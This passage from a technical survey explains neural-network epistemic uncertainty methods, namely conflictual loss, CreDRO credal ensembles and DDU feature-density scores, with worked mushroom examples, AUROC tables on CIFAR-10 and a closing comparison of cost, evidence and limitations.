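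Fellaji and colleagues report that the conflictual loss restored both requirements in their experiments without harming accuracy, calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It therefore addresses the shrinking disagreement in large networks. But the requirements concern only the direction in which mutual information changes, so doubling every value would satisfy them equally well. They deliberately propose no score for its size, because the correct size depends on the prior.

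### Credal ensembles

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the model treats as plausible. CreDRO, the method introduced in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026), builds one from an ensemble whose members are trained to handle different amounts of distribution shift.

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a network for the worst case within a set of possible data distributions. CreDRO does this by training member $i$ on only the fraction $\delta_i$ of each batch with the highest loss. The fractions are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1, so with five members and batches of 128 images, the members train on 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images per batch.

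For each class, the members' lowest and highest probabilities form an interval. The credal set contains every distribution that stays within these intervals, and the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest measures epistemic uncertainty. If three members give a mushroom probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being edible, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The entropy ranges from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the measure is 0.53 bits, compared with a mutual information of 0.35 bits.

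The next table shows AUROCs for five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, separating the effect of robust training from that of the credal measure.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training, mutual information | Robust training, mutual information | Ordinary training, credal measure | Robust training, credal measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.966 |
| Places365 | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.904 | 0.916 |
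| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.923 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.888 | 0.898 |

Both changes help on every dataset, but it is less clear that the simulated shifts are the cause. Raising the smallest fraction from 0.5 to 0.9 made the members' training much more alike but hardly changed the AUROCs. The last member of the ensemble of 20 has a fraction of 1, so it trains on the ordinary loss, yet it classified 95.6% of the test images correctly, compared with about 94.3% for the members of an ordinary ensemble. Some other difference between the training runs may therefore explain part of the advantage.

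Wrong labels, as well as rare conditions, can cause high loss. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the training labels, the AUROC for house numbers dropped from 0.966 to 0.889. This was still higher than the 0.837 for ordinary training with the credal measure.

They also trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on two other hospitals with different scanners. Discarding the most uncertain images raised accuracy more with CreDRO than with a plain ensemble. Like AUROC, this test measures only how well the method ranks images by uncertainty.

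The credal measure depends on the number of members, because an extra member can widen an interval but never narrow it. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, average uncertainty rose from 0.198 with five members to 0.327 with twenty, although the training data were the same.

Robust training also only reweights existing examples, so it cannot give any weight to conditions missing from the data. With a fraction of 0.5, each selected example counts double, so snowy mornings that make up 5% of the data could receive at most 10% of the weight.

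### Distance and density in feature space

Distance- and density-based scores need only one network. They use its features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), a method from 2023, works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier with constraints that help its features preserve distances between inputs.
2. Compute the features of all training inputs.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class.
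4. For a new input, add up the densities of its features under these Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty.

Where the density is high, the entropy of the classifier's probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty.

Agreement between networks does not affect such a score. In an earlier example, three classifiers all classified a mushroom with a 60 cm cap as poisonous. If the caps in the training data average 11 cm with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, this cap is about 33 standard deviations above the mean, and a density score based on cap width would flag it.

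The score fails when an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. If cap width was enough to separate the training mushrooms, the network may have learned to ignore colour. A bright blue mushroom with an 11 cm cap would then have the same features as an ordinary one of that width, so any score computed from those features, including density, would be the same for both.

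To prevent this, the feature function $\phi$ should keep different inputs apart:

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert \geq a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \quad\text{for some } a>0.$$

Residual networks, whose layers add a learned change $g(x)$ to their input $x$, can satisfy this condition. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $k<1$, then

$$\lVert x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\rVert \geq (1-k)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

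The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such layers with $k=0.5$ could still shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000. DDU's original experiments used a corresponding limit of 3 for individual layers, which is too large for the inequality to guarantee anything.

The constraints nevertheless seem to help. In those experiments, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, density in a wide residual network had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.961 without the constraint on stretching. Mutual information in an ensemble of the same architecture reached 0.972. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the ensemble's mutual information did better than density, scoring 0.910 against 0.896. Gillis and Trappenberg now rate DDU and two related single-network methods as top-tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation than an ensemble.

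A density does not measure how wrong a prediction may be. Converting it into an interval expressed in minutes requires low-density examples with known errors, and held-out data from familiar cases contain few of them.

### Cost and evidence

Researchers have evaluated most of these methods by accuracy, calibration or ranking, and have seldom checked whether the estimated epistemic uncertainty is the right size. The table compares the resources these methods need with those of a plain ensemble.

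| Method | Cost | Evidence | Missing quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance factor or temperature | One constant fitted on held-out data | Restored coverage in the 2026 car test, but uncertainty about pressure still lagged behind error | How the ratio of error to spread changes under shift |
| Conformal intervals | Held-out data and a sort | Guaranteed average coverage under exchangeability; overconfident on many of Gustafsson and colleagues' shifted datasets | Coverage after a shift; the epistemic part |
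| Diversity penalty | Members train together | Worse accuracy in 61% of 134 large-network ensembles (Abe and colleagues) | The correct amount of disagreement |
| Mixed architectures | Several designs to build and tune | Slight gains, smaller than those from stronger members (Abe and colleagues) | Errors common to all designs |
| Local posteriors | Extra tuning; up to 100 stored weight vectors per member | Help small ensembles; little or no gain from about ten members (Jordahn and colleagues, 2025) | Bias |
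| Conflictual loss | One extra term in the loss | Restores the expected trends with data and model size (Fellaji and colleagues, 2024) | The correct size, which depends on the prior |
| CreDRO | About 5% more training time | Better ranking than plain ensembles on five image datasets (Wang and colleagues, 2026) | Conditions absent from the data; a size independent of the number of members |
| Feature density | One network instead of several | Top-tier detection (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) | Differences that the features discard; the size of the error |
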